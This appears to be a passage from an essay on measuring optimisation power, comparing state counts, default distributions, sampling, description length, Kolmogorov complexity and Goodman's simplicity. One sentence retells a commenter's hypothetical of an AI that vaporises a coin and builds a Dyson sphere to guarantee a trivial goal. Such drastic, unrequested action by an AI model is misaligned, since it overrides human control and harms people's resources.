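After choosing the variables, we also need to decide how much weight to give each of their values. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that calling the basin "larger" and the target "smaller" implicitly assumes a uniform distribution over configurations. If the basin contains more configurations than the target but is less probable, then moving from the basin to the target isn't optimisation, because it was likely to happen anyway. Similarly, the bottom of the marble's bowl is a small part of its area, but it has nearly all of the probability if we measure where the marble will be after a minute without intervention.

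Phase-space volume is also a poor baseline for everyday achievements because it ignores the starting situation. Almost all of the volume available to a large isolated system belongs to microstates near thermodynamic equilibrium, which contain no bottles, tables or people. "Someone is holding a water bottle" therefore takes up the same tiny fraction of the total volume whether the bottle was within reach or had to be built atom by atom. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses nearly the same comparison to argue that a sensible measure should give much less credit for picking up a bottle that is already there. Such a measure requires a baseline that starts from the actual surroundings.

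### The world without the optimiser

The default distribution, which describes the world without the optimiser, provides such a baseline. The commenter's other example is getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. With a default distribution for each place, getting one in the desert earns more bits, as it should. But the commenter asks how we know that a taco is less likely to turn up in the desert, and concludes that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". We have to put most of what we wanted to learn about the task's difficulty into the baseline before we can use the formula.

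Altair had already encountered this problem in 2012, in the post whose commenters suggested replacing an optimiser's output with noise. He could not see how to specify the possible world-states "in the absence of" the optimiser. This could mean that its matter has vanished, that the matter is still there but inactive, or that the optimiser never existed. The second reading also requires deciding what counts as doing nothing. Treating the optimiser as separate from the world would simplify matters, but Altair thought this was false and that the error could cause trouble later. If the optimiser is instead part of each world-state, we again have Armstrong's problem of deciding which states are the same apart from the optimiser.

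Removing an optimiser and disabling it can produce very different scores. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 21 degrees in winter. If we remove the thermostat and the heater stays off, the room is in that range one time in 64. If we instead jam the thermostat so that the heater runs constantly, the room is in range one time in four. Keeping the room in range then scores 6 bits against the first baseline and 2 bits against the second. If nobody had ever invented thermostats, the building might have a different heating system and possibly thicker walls. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* leaves the choice of baseline open. Its default distribution can describe what we expect if we don't act, if we take some default action, or even before we act.

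A baseline also has to specify when the target must occur. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* argues that the probability of a state means the probability that the system passes through it during some interval, so it assigns probabilities to trajectories (whole histories of the system) instead of states. The length of the interval can matter a lot. Suppose a fault resets each of four switches at random once a minute, with on and off equally likely. All four are on at a particular minute with probability 1/16, so arranging this counts as 4 bits of optimisation. The chance that it happens at least once in ten minutes is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48%, so ensuring that it happens at some point in those ten minutes counts as only 1.07 bits.

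Altair later proposed a way to get a default from the system's own behaviour, without deleting anything. His draft *The optimization toolbox* (2023) defines relative optimisation as the number of bits a system gains between a starting state and a later one. It defines counterfactual optimisation as this gain minus the average gain over all starting states, or over a sample of them. Some systems move up the ordering by default, so the subtraction is meant to show whether a particular trajectory did better than the system usually does.

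A marble in a bowl can be at eight heights, all equally weighted, with lower ones ranked as better. Wherever it starts, it ends at the bottom, which scores 3 bits. A marble that starts at the top, which scores zero, gains 3 bits. The average gain over all eight starting heights is 1.91 bits, so this marble's counterfactual optimisation, its gain minus the average, is 1.09 bits. A marble that starts at the bottom gains nothing and gets −1.91 bits. The bowl acts on both marbles in the same way, so the difference reflects only how much room each had to improve.

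In a closed, reversible system with equally weighted states, the correction has no effect if the average covers every starting state. The dynamics merely rearrange the states, so the scores after an hour are the same numbers as before in a different order, and the average gain is zero. Altair's method can detect a tendency to improve only if the model leaves out some variables, as the marble model leaves out heat, or if the sample of starting states is special in some way. The result then depends on the choice of variables and sample, much as it depended before on the choice of counterfactual.

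The default distribution can still be useful. In a repeatable situation, one can run a controlled comparison, with the thermostat connected in half of the trials and disconnected in the others. The disconnected trials give a default distribution that anyone can check, if everyone agrees on what counts as disconnecting the thermostat. No comparable experiment exists for a unique event or a process as widespread as evolution, so the score is only as trustworthy as the model of what would otherwise have happened.

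### An observer's expectations

Perhaps the measure should be the probabilities that some observer assigns. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* takes this idea seriously because it treats both probability and possibility as subjective. It argues that only one trajectory of the world ever happens and that the rest are possibilities somebody has in mind.

The post then points out a puzzle in its own proposal. An optimiser is supposed to hit a small target reliably, but if size is probability and the observer expects the optimiser to succeed, the target isn't small. An optimiser's successes therefore seem to show less power the more confidence it deserves. Suppose you are 90% sure that a skilled locksmith will open a safe. Opening it then counts as 0.15 bits. If you gave a clumsy locksmith only one chance in sixteen, the same result would count as 4 bits.

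A commenter on the post replies that the relevant size is how likely the target would be without any agent, or with an agent that acts at random. The target can be improbable without the agent and very probable with it. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a locksmith is working on a safe. The safe opens 90% of the time with a locksmith and once in 1,024 times without one. Your overall probability that it opens is about 45%, so the opening counts as 1.15 bits under your unconditional beliefs, but 10 bits if you condition on there being no locksmith.

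The authors accept that this works when the optimiser's presence is only one possibility, but they doubt that it can define an optimising system. They argue that once we condition on such a system existing, the target is no longer improbable, so the system no longer counts as optimising. This objection is too strong if the definition keeps its baseline fixed. Learning that a locksmith is at work changes the probability that the safe will open, but not how often safes open by themselves. The objection does identify a real limit on ordinary conditional probability. An observer who is certain that the optimiser exists gives its absence a probability of zero, so the usual formula for conditioning on that absence would require dividing by zero. Such an observer needs a causal model of what would happen if someone removed the optimiser, which turns the puzzle about expected success into Altair's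 problem. According to a footnote to the post, it is unclear how to define this counterfactual in a principled way.

A similar argument arose in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. One commenter objected that if power depends on prior probabilities, then learning how an agent works makes its results less optimised, and someone who writes an optimisation algorithm and knows where it will end up can no longer call it an optimisation algorithm. Altair answered that the score assumes the absence of an optimiser, so knowing what the algorithm will do doesn't affect the score. He also distinguished the measure of optimisation from its definition. A system optimises if its state moves up an ordering, and the bits measure how much it optimises, much as length measures the size of an object without defining what an object is.

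Another commenter still objected that length seems to belong to the object, while probabilities belong to whoever is describing it. Two people with different beliefs about the desert will assign different scores to the same taco. This is true of the measure, but how damaging it is depends on what they disagree about. If they disagree about how often an unattended safe opens, they can watch unattended safes, and their scores should converge. More evidence will not help if they disagree about which of several counterfactuals "default" refers to.

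Using an observer's beliefs as the baseline also requires removing every belief that depends on the optimiser. Suppose you don't know which weeds a gardener will pull up next, but you do know that the flower bed will look tidy on Friday. If you made the gardener's movements random but kept your belief about Friday, tidiness would have a high default probability and the gardener would appear to have almost no power. You would also need to remove the belief about Friday and your expectation that the neighbours will admire the bed. To decide which beliefs to remove, you must already know which part of the world is the gardener and what the gardener affects. The baseline is therefore better suited to measuring an already identified optimiser than to finding one.

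### Estimating the size by sampling

Even if people agree on a default distribution, they may not be able to calculate the integral. Random sampling can estimate a default probability, just as it can estimate a count. *How to measure optimisation power* quotes a wiki entry that calls a solution one in a million if finding one as good would take a million random tries, but objects that the meaning of "random try" is unclear.

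A default distribution answers that question, since each try is one draw from it. But the method doesn't determine which distribution to use. A program that picks a cube's side length at random will give an estimate that half of all cubes have sides of at most 1 cm, while one that picks the volume at random will give an estimate of an eighth. Running either program longer makes its estimate more precise but doesn't bring the two estimates closer together.

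Detecting n bits takes about 2ⁿ draws, because a target with probability 2⁻ⁿ turns up once in that many draws on average. There is still a 37% chance of missing it in 2ⁿ draws, and a 95% chance of at least one hit takes about three times as many. Estimating the probability well takes even more draws. With around 100 hits, the estimate is typically off by about 10%, or 0.14 bits, but collecting 100 hits at 20 bits takes about 100 million draws.

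A sample in which no draw matches the optimiser still gives a lower bound on its power. If a million independent draws all do worse than the optimiser, then with 95% confidence the default probability of doing at least as well is below about three in a million, so the optimiser has at least 18.3 bits of power. The true figure might be 20 bits or 2,000, and this sample is too small to tell which. Random trials are therefore most informative about weak optimisers, whose results the default sometimes matches.

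Fitting a curve to the sample and calculating how quickly its tail shrinks can go further, but large scores are very sensitive to the choice of curve. Suppose an optimiser's result is five standard deviations above the default average. If the default outcomes follow a normal distribution, the result is worth 21.7 bits. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the same result is worth 11.2 bits. Very few sampled outcomes would lie far enough out to show which distribution is right.

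Sometimes the ordering provides a better shortcut. If the default is a random process that unfolds over time, one can estimate how often it reaches a moderately good state, then start new runs from the states reached and estimate how often those get to the next level, and so on. If there are ten levels and a sixteenth of the runs pass each one, the final target has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or 40 bits. A thousand runs per level, or ten thousand in total, can give a usable estimate for a target that ten thousand direct samples would almost certainly miss. This method requires intermediate states from which the target is easier to reach. A combination lock with 2⁴⁰ settings that gives no sign of partial success has no such states, so if the default is random guessing, estimating the probability takes either about a trillion tries or a calculation from the lock's design.

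## Description length as a measure of a predicate

Description length is the number of bits needed to state a predicate in a fixed language. Unlike counting and weighting, it does not start from the states that satisfy the predicate.

A small language for the panel of four switches needs only seven symbols: the atomic sentences s₁ to s₄, where s₁ means "switch 1 is on", and the connectives "not", "and" and "or". Three bits are enough to encode each symbol. Formulas need no brackets if "and" and "or" come before the two sentences they join. "Switches 1 and 2 are on" becomes "and s₁ s₂", whose three symbols take 9 bits. Different formulas can have the same extension, so the description length of a predicate is the length of the shortest formula with its extension.

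In the table below, every state that satisfies a predicate also satisfies all the predicates beneath it.

| Predicate | States | Optimisation power if this is the target set | Shortest formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four switches are on | 1 | 4 bits | 21 bits |
| Switches 1, 2 and 3 are on | 2 | 3 bits | 15 bits |
| Switches 1 and 2 are on | 4 | 2 bits | 9 bits |
| Switch 1 is on | 8 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
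| Switch 1 or 2 is on | 12 | 0.42 bits | 9 bits |
| Switch 1, 2 or 3 is on | 14 | 0.19 bits | 15 bits |
| At least one switch is on | 15 | 0.09 bits | 21 bits |
| Any state at all | 16 | 0 bits | 12 bits |

In the top four rows, description length is a good measure of how specific a predicate is. Each further condition on an independent switch halves the set, which adds one bit of power, and lengthens the formula by two symbols, or 6 bits. Length and power rise together, but at different rates. With n switches, each condition needs about log₂ n bits to identify its switch, but adds only one bit of power. The rates match if the language can only give the settings of the first k switches in order, at one bit per switch. The length is then k bits plus the bits needed to mark where the list ends.

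The pattern reverses below the fourth row. "At least one switch is on" excludes only one state, but its formula is as long as the formula for "all four switches are on".

### Why length is not a measure

A measure never gives a subset a larger value than the set that contains it, or never a smaller value if we reverse the scale. Description length breaks both rules. "Switch 1 is on" has a shorter formula than its subset "switches 1 and 2 are on", and also a shorter one than "switch 1 or 2 is on", which contains it. *What is the Problem of Simplicity?* (Sober, 2002) discusses a similar case from curve-fitting. Every straight line y = a + bx is also a curve of the form y = a + bx + cx², with c equal to zero. The straight lines are a subset of these curves, yet their formula is shorter and has fewer adjustable parameters. Sober points out that two common ideas of simplicity conflict here, because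 the hypothesis with fewer parameters makes more assumptions.

Negation causes a worse problem, because a predicate and its negation have nearly the same description length. Putting "not" in front of a formula adds 3 bits, and negating the result gives back the original predicate, so the two lengths never differ by more than 3 bits. "All four switches are on" takes 21 bits and "not all four switches are on" takes 24, although the first holds in one state and the second in fifteen. If a measure always gave a set and its complement nearly equal sizes, every set would fill about half the space.

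Description length is also not additive over disjoint predicates. "Switches 1 and 2 are on" takes 9 bits and "switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off" takes 12, for a total of 21. No state satisfies both, and together they cover exactly the states in which switch 1 is on, but "switch 1 is on" takes only 3 bits.

### Most predicates have no short description

The panel has 16 states, and a predicate can include or exclude each one, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 predicates with different extensions. A 16-bit string can identify any of them, with a 1 for each state that satisfies the predicate and a 0 for each state that does not.

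No code can make the descriptions of most predicates much shorter. There are only 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 binary strings shorter than 12 bits, so fewer than one predicate in sixteen can have a description that short. In general, a code can save more than c bits on fewer than one predicate in 2ᶜ. A hundred switches have 2¹⁰⁰ states, so a typical predicate takes about 2¹⁰⁰ bits to describe, which is more than 10³⁰.

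A typical predicate in the panel is easy to satisfy despite its long description. About 79% of the predicates hold in between six and ten states, so hitting one counts as between 0.68 and 1.42 bits of optimisation power.

The length also depends on how many predicates have the same size. In *The Power and Perils of MDL*, Adriaans and Vitányi use a code that names a set of d elements from a known collection of m by its place in a list of all such sets. The code length in bits is log₂ of the number of ways to choose d elements from m. On the panel, a set of one state takes 4 bits to name, a set of eight takes 13.7, and a set of fifteen takes 4 again. Some sets follow a pattern and so have much shorter descriptions than this code provides. Adriaans and Vitányi call the difference the set's randomness deficiency. A set with almost no randomness deficiency has no simple property that distinguishes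 it from most other sets of its size.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The panel language needs long sentences to express simple patterns. For a hundred switches, "all switches are on" takes a hundred atomic sentences joined by 99 "ands", whereas a programming language can express it with a short loop. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Adriaans and Vitányi apply this to a finite set A by requiring the program to print a list of A's members and then stop. One could instead require a program that tests whether a given state belongs to A. If the state space is finite and known, a loop that tests every state turns a testing program into a listing program, so the shortest programs of the two kinds differ in length by at most a constant.

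The choice of machine matters less than one might expect. Suppose K₁ and K₂ are the complexities in two programming languages. A proof in the encyclopedia article *Kolmogorov complexity* uses an interpreter, a program in the first language that runs programs written in the second. Joining the interpreter to the shortest program for s in the second language gives a program for s in the first, so

K₁(s) ≤ K₂(s) + c,

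where c is the length of the interpreter. An interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse inequality with another constant. This is the invariance theorem: changing the machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on s.

For small objects, the constant can be larger than every difference in description length that matters. An interpreter may take thousands of bits, whereas no predicate on the panel needs more than 16 bits in the simplest code. A universal machine can also be designed to output any one chosen object from a one-bit program. The theorem is informative when the objects are large and the machines are fairly ordinary.

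K also has a practical drawback, because no algorithm can compute it for every object. One can run more and more programs in parallel and record the length of the shortest one that has produced the object so far. This length is an upper bound that eventually reaches K, but there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might yet produce the object.

Predicate length is still not a measure when predicates are written as programs instead of formulas. A fixed amount of extra code turns a program that lists A into one that lists everything outside A, so a set and its complement still have nearly equal complexities.

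### Three different lengths

The description length of a predicate is easy to confuse with two lengths that belong to single states. A hundred switches that are alternately on and off are an example of a single state.

- *The length of a predicate.* This arrangement satisfies "exactly fifty switches are on", which a short program can test. The length of that program describes the whole set of such arrangements.
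- *The length of the state.* A short program can also print this particular arrangement, by repeating "on, off" fifty times. Most arrangements with fifty switches on have no such pattern. There are about 10²⁹ of them, and it takes about 96 bits to identify a typical one.
- *The length of the state under a probability model.* An efficient code gives shorter codewords to more probable states, and a state with probability P gets about −log₂ P bits. If every switch is on or off with equal probability, the alternating arrangement takes 100 bits. If each switch is on with probability 3/4, it takes 120.8 bits.

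The last of these lengths changes with the model even though the state stays the same. Adriaans and Vitányi (2009), in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, make a related point about entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a random variable. A single known arrangement has zero entropy, so people who want a more useful number often calculate the entropy of all arrangements that share certain features with it. The result depends on which features they choose. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this choice because it applies to an individual object, although it is still defined relative to a machine.

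One can combine the lengths. To describe a state, it is enough to describe a set A that contains it and then give its position in the list of A's members, so

K(x) ≤ K(A) + log₂|A| + c,

where |A| is the number of states in A. Both rules for the size of a predicate appear here, the description length as K(A) and the count as log₂|A|. The minimum description length principle in statistics uses a similar sum to choose between models. *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)* describes the older form of the method, which minimises the length of the model plus the length of the data under that model. The page's author finds the idea appealing but is not altogether convinced, partly because someone has to choose the code for the models.

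### From lengths to a genuine measure

Giving each predicate the size 2 to the power of minus its length does not repair predicate length as a measure, because a part of the space can then be larger than the whole. In the panel language, "switch 1 is on" would have size 1/8, while the whole space, whose predicate is 12 bits long, would have size 1/4,096.

Description length gives a measure if we assign weights to states instead of predicates. Let each state x have weight 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾, and let the size of a predicate be the sum of the weights of the states that satisfy it. The size of a disjunction of disjoint predicates is then the sum of their sizes, as a measure requires.

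The total weight is finite even when there are infinitely many states, provided that no program is the beginning of another. Machines with this property are called prefix machines. If we generate a sequence of bits by flipping a fair coin, it begins with a given program of length L with probability 2⁻ᴸ. It can begin with at most one program, because if it began with two, one would be the beginning of the other. The probabilities of all programs therefore add up to at most 1. So do the weights of all states, since each weight is the probability of the shortest program for a different state.

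The same experiment leads to the universal distribution. Let m(x) be the probability that the machine outputs x when coin flips provide its program:

m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p that outputs x.

Algorithmic probability, which comes from the work of Ray Solomonoff, is connected with program length. *Parsimonious Inference* (2021) uses this connection to assign plausibility to different descriptions of what a learning system assumes before it sees data.

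The shortest program for x is one term in the sum, so m(x) is at least 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾. Longer programs for x add to the sum, but by Leonid Levin's coding theorem, −log₂ m(x) and K(x) differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x. The proof constructs a short description for any state with a large total. A program of fixed length runs all programs in parallel, keeps a running total for each output and assigns shorter codewords as the totals grow. As the total for x approaches m(x), x receives a codeword of about −log₂ m(x) bits. A state with enough long programs to make m(x) large must therefore have a short one too, so it makes little difference whether we use 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾ or m(x) as its weight.

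Under the resulting measure, a target set with a short description is never extremely small, but a large set can still have a long description. Suppose a program of length K(A) lists the members of a non-empty target set A. A slightly longer program can print the first member and stop, so that member has a complexity of at most K(A) + c and A has a weight of at least 2^(−K(A) − c). Hitting A therefore requires at most K(A) + c bits of optimisation power. A random-looking half of a huge space takes an enormous description, but it may include some very simple states, which would give it a large weight.

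The measure also gives finite scores to agents that use a printer with no upper limit. Suppose an agent prefers larger numbers and prints some number below 10¹⁰⁰. The target set includes 10¹⁰⁰, which a short program can print, so the agent's power is at most the length of that program.

Changing the machine changes each weight by at most a constant factor, so every score shifts by a bounded number of bits. The exact scores are not computable, because K is not. A more basic concern is that simplicity may be the wrong baseline, since the universal distribution describes what a machine produces from random programs, which may have little to do with how a room behaves when someone disconnects its thermostat.

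### Utility maximisation as compression

The forum post *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) connects optimisation with description length in another way. It shows that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe the world in a suitable code. In one example, the code comes from a model in which there is probably a house. World-states with a house get shorter codewords than those with piles of lumber, so building the house shortens the description.

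The construction uses two probability models. M₁(θ) gives the actual distribution of the world-state X, which depends on the optimiser's choice θ. M₂ determines the code. The optimiser chooses θ to reduce

E[ −log₂ P(X | M₂) ], where X follows M₁(θ).

If we start with M₂, we can define the utility of a state as log₂ P(x | M₂), and minimising the expected length is then the same as maximising expected utility. If we start with a utility function u over finitely many states, we can define

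P(x | M₂) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z,

where α is any positive number and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The code length of x is then log₂ Z − αu(x), which falls as utility rises.

On the switch panel, let utility be the number of switches on, and let α be 1. The weights 2^(αu(x)) add up to 81, so a state with k switches on has a code length of log₂ 81 − k, or about 6.34 − k bits. Each extra switch that is on shortens the code by one bit. Under M₂, each switch is then on independently with probability 2/3.

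This result uses the length of a state under a given probability model, not the length of the goal predicate or the Kolmogorov complexity of the state. A commenter described someone who wants a wall with as many cubby-holes as possible, which makes the wall more complex. Johnswentworth answered that the code should give smooth walls even longer codewords. The "compressed" world may therefore be complicated by any ordinary standard. M₂ also differs from a default distribution because it makes the desired states probable.

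Johnswentworth splits the expected length into the entropy of X and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the actual distribution from M₂, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. If the entropy is fixed, only the divergence can change, so the optimiser's task is to make the world look as much like M₂ as possible. That description can mislead if the entropy is not fixed. On the panel, an optimiser that matches M₂ exactly gets an average length of 3.67 bits, all from entropy, while one that turns every switch on gets 2.34 bits, all from divergence, and has higher utility. Johnswentworth's remedy is to add variables to the model so that the total entropy stays the same whatever the optimiser does, with M₂ treating all values of the added variables as equally likely.

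The commenter localdeity objected to the title with an example. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, and someone hates a randomly chosen quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Identifying one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits, so optimising the world saves only 0.42 bits, however much the person cares. Stating the goal itself would take about 10³⁰ bits, because the hated states follow no pattern. Johnswentworth considers the small saving a feature, because a large target is easy to hit and leaves plenty of room for others' preferences.

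That reply relies on a comparison with the full 100 bits, which is the count of states expressed in bits. The code for this utility function does not determine the saving by itself. Moving from a hated state to a liked one saves α bits, and johnswentworth's derivation allows α to be any positive number without changing the preferences. The result shows that every utility function corresponds to a family of codes, but it does not measure how small a target is.

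Daniel Kokotajlo raised a separate difficulty in the comments, which is that utility may be unlimited. No code length can be less than zero, so there is a best possible score, yet someone who wants as many paperclips as possible can always do better. Johnswentworth answers by capping utility and then raising the cap. If utility is the number of paperclips, α is 1 and the maximum is n − 1 paperclips, then a state with k paperclips takes about n − k bits. As n grows, the length for any fixed k grows without limit, but one more paperclip always shortens it by one bit. In the limit, states therefore still differ in length by a definite number of bits, but there is no absolute length from which to calculate the size of a target.

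### The choice of vocabulary

The description length of a predicate depends on the language used to describe it. Sober illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before the year 2050 or blue after it, and "bleen" if it is blue before 2050 or green after it. In English, "all emeralds are green" is shorter than "all emeralds are green until 2050 and then blue". In a language with "grue" and "bleen" but no colour words, the first hypothesis becomes "all emeralds are grue until 2050 and then bleen", which is longer than the second, "all emeralds are grue".

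Suppose we replace the panel's atomic sentence "switch 2 is on" with "switch 2 matches switch 1", meaning that both are on or both are off. The new vocabulary describes the same sixteen states, and every predicate still holds in the same number of them. But the description of "switch 2 is on" grows from 3 bits to 24, and that of "switch 2 matches switch 1" shrinks from 24 bits to 3.

Sober concludes that measures based on the form of sentences inevitably vary with the language, and that measures based on probability avoid this because logically equivalent sentences have the same probability. Counting and weighting share this advantage, but it is limited, because a vocabulary that changes the list of states, as with the coloured lamp, can still change the counts.

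The invariance theorem limits how much translation between description languages can change description length, but it does not remove the effect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*, some enthusiasts think Kolmogorov complexity solves the problem of measuring simplicity because it is objective up to a constant. The article also reports the objection that such measures do not distinguish between kinds of pattern, so someone must first decide whether regularities in green or in grue should count.

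Goodman tried to measure the simplicity of a vocabulary without counting symbols. His method assigns a complexity value to a theory's basis, the set of predicates it leaves undefined, according to their logical properties, such as how many things each predicate relates and whether it is symmetric. Roughly, a basis is more complex if it can express more. In one version, two predicates that each relate two things had a total value of 6, but one could merge them into a single four-place predicate with a value of 5. The merger did not make the basis simpler, since one can recover the original pair from the merged predicate. Goodman (1950), in *An improvement in the theory of simplicity*, therefore required two kinds of basis to have the same value, in the absence of contrary indications, if each can always replace the other. Goodman (1952), in *New notes on simplicity*, added a step that replaces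 predicates that can relate a thing to itself with the simplest adequate set of predicates that cannot.

Suppes (1956), in *Nelson Goodman on the Concept of Logical Simplicity*, argued that the method still fails when one predicate is definable from another. If a basis contains only "is at least as tall as", including "is the same height as" adds nothing, because two people are the same height exactly when each is at least as tall as the other. But Goodman gives every predicate a positive value and sums the values, which makes the larger basis more complex. Suppes used a theorem of Alfred Tarski's to show that two bases that can replace each other may differ in value by any amount. He also objected that Goodman's scheme ignores connections between predicates, although nearly every interesting theory depends on them.

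Others doubted that the expressive power of a vocabulary is the right thing to measure. The Copernican and Ptolemaic theories of the planets arguably need equally rich concepts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, yet most people find the Copernican theory much simpler. According to *Technical notes on a theory of simplicity*, Goodman's measure also fails to rank different kinds of order relation satisfactorily. Samuel Richmond's generalisation of the measure does better by counting how many distinct structures appear in small parts of a theory's models.

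Suppes preferred Kemeny's approach, which measures a theory's complexity by the number of ways it could be true in a universe with a given number of individuals. This again counts states, and it gives the same value to the two bases for height. By this measure, a theory is also simpler whenever it rules out more. Goodman replied that "all maple trees, and all sassafras trees in Eagleville, are deciduous" rules out more than "all maple trees are deciduous" but is hardly simpler. For an optimiser's target, the extra clause should make the set smaller, and under Kemeny's count it does, so the example is an objection only to using the count as a measure of simplicity.

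Even a perfected version of Goodman's method would not choose between "green" and "grue", because both are one-place predicates and so have the same value. A more recent proposal starts from measurement. *On the role of simplicity in science* (2013) addresses the argument that any theory becomes trivially simple in a suitable language, and objects that people usually apply it to toy theories or with little regard for empirical content. Scorzato's *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s New Riddle of induction* argues that one must characterise the complexity of a theory's assumptions together with what counts as a direct measurement. On the panel, this would favour "switch 2 is on", which one can check by looking at a single switch. If the switches were covered and a lamp lit up whenever switches 1 and 2 matched, the proposal would favour the other vocabulary.

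## Cases where the count and the description length disagree

A small target can have a short or a long description, and so can a large one. Strings of 1,000 bits provide examples of all four combinations. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such strings, and each counts once. The string r records the results of 1,000 coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

A code with four templates, one for each target in the table, gives each description an exact length. Two bits select the template, and if the template mentions r, the description must also include r in full.

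| Combination | Target set | Strings in it | Optimisation power | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, short | All the bits are the same | 2 | 999 bits | 2 bits |
| Small, long | The string is r, or r with every bit flipped | 2 | 999 bits | 1,001 bits |
| Large, short | The first bit is 1 | 2⁹⁹⁹ | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Large, long | The places where r has a 1 contain an even number of 1s | 2⁹⁹⁹ | 1 bit | 1,002 bits |

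The second target needs only 999 bits for r, because the code can always write out whichever of the two strings begins with 0 and omit that first bit. The fourth target contains exactly half of all strings, because flipping a bit in one of r's places changes whether the number of 1s is even or odd.

The code is designed to give the templates short descriptions. An ordinary programming language might need a few hundred bits to describe each one, but it would hardly shorten r. For any language chosen before the coin tosses, the chance that r has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself is below one in a thousand.

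The comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* give two less abstract examples. In the first, the village idiot learns the password of an enormous abandoned bank account. If the password is random, the target is a single string that no short rule generates, and hitting it gives the idiot more optimisation power than Einstein, though nobody would call the idiot more intelligent. In the second, an AI system's only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss. This target is large and easy to describe. The system scores about one bit even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects a star's energy, to keep checking forever that the coin is gone.

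### Constant bits and a pleasant song

The small target with a short description led to a dispute in 2008. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, published that October, Yudkowsky asked economists to improve on his rough idea of dividing optimisation power by resources, but he defended the count of equally good solutions as more useful than any other simple measure he could think of. A commenter whom he addresses as Toby complained that Yudkowsky had given no precise examples, and offered two tasks. The commenter was probably the philosopher Toby Ord, since Ord signed another comment to Yudkowsky with his full name.

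Two tasks each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success scores 10,000,000 − 1 = 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be a nice-sounding song when a computer plays it as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits. Yet a few lines of code complete the first task almost at once, while the song looks much harder, and Toby thought that producing it takes more intelligence.

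Toby described the set of songs as millions of times larger, but a factor of a million lowers the score by only 20 bits, and the true factor must be far greater. Ten million bits hold 78 seconds of music at 128 kilobits per second, a common rate for MP3 files. If one could freely change 1% of the bits in a good song of that length without spoiling it, that song alone would have 2^100,000 acceptable versions, and the score would be at most 9.9 million bits.

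Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because we see a short program that solves it. We invent the program without noticing any effort, and it comes up very early in a search through possible programs. A mind that missed the pattern might struggle to adjust each bit, or to turn a single verdict on the whole string into a rule for correcting its parts. Another mind might find it very easy to sing MP3s. And if the searcher tried strings at random, with a tester whose workings it could not see, the first task would be the harder one. (Yudkowsky calls the strings "alternating", but there are also exactly two alternating strings, so the slip changes nothing.)

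A later commenter accepted the last point for a tester that answers only "good" or "bad", but said that this changes the problem. If the tester gives a graded score and the searcher can learn from it, the constant string is again much easier to find than the song.

Suppose the tester reports how many neighbouring pairs of bits match. The searcher can start with any string, flip every bit from the second onwards, and keep the change if the score rises. This changes only whether the first two bits match. Repeating the step from the third bit, the fourth and so on finds a constant string in at most ten million tests. If the tester answered only yes or no, random search would take about 2^9,999,999 tries on average. A graded score for songs would help much less at the start, because nearly all random files are equally bad noise.

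### Power, difficulty and impressiveness

In his reply, Yudkowsky defends the count as a measure of rarity, but he concedes that it matches difficulty only for a searcher that knows nothing about the task and gets only a yes or no for each complete attempt. Hardly any real optimiser works like that. In the post itself, he acknowledges that some spaces are easier to search than others, but he takes random selection as the base case because he sees no other absolute standard of easiness. On a smooth slope, natural selection moves down in small steps, while a human can use the first and second derivatives to jump ahead. He doubts that either method reveals the slope's inherent easiness.

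Repeating one bit and singing pleasant songs are less symmetrical tasks than the example of a mind that sings MP3s suggests. By the invariance theorem, a program that repeats one bit is short in every ordinary language. A program that produces pleasant songs is short only in a language that already contains a lot of information about human hearing and taste. The singing mind must contain that information, while a mind that finds repetition easy needs nothing comparable. Toby's sense that the song requires more therefore reflects more than a human habit of thought.

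Yudkowsky calls what Toby had in mind impressiveness and thinks it is "best constructed out of a more primitive notion of 'optimization'", but he does not construct it. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, calculating impressiveness would require a lot of information about humans, including how they narrow down a search and whether they look for a solution or for a program that produces solutions.

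Yudkowsky argues against starting from impressiveness. Researchers had recently written a program that plays provably correct checkers from the usual starting position. If a task stops requiring optimisation once a program can do it mechanically, then checkers requires none. Some commenters thought this was Yudkowsky's own view, and he explained that he considers the program the most powerful possible optimiser for checkers from that position, though perhaps not the most efficient.

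This argument works against a measure based on what impresses people, since people change their minds when they learn a trick. It does not work against Kolmogorov complexity. The shortest program that plays perfect checkers had the same length before anyone wrote a solver, and finding a solver can only lower our upper bound on that length.

Description length has a different defect as a measure of difficulty, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. In a third task of Toby's, the output must encode a solution to a large travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Again only two strings qualify, so if the strings are ten million bits long, success is worth 9,999,999 bits, the same as for a constant string. If a short program generates the positions of the cities, a slightly longer one can find the best routes by trying them all, so this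 target has a short description too. The task therefore scores close to the constant-string task on both measures, although the exhaustive program would run for an absurdly long time.

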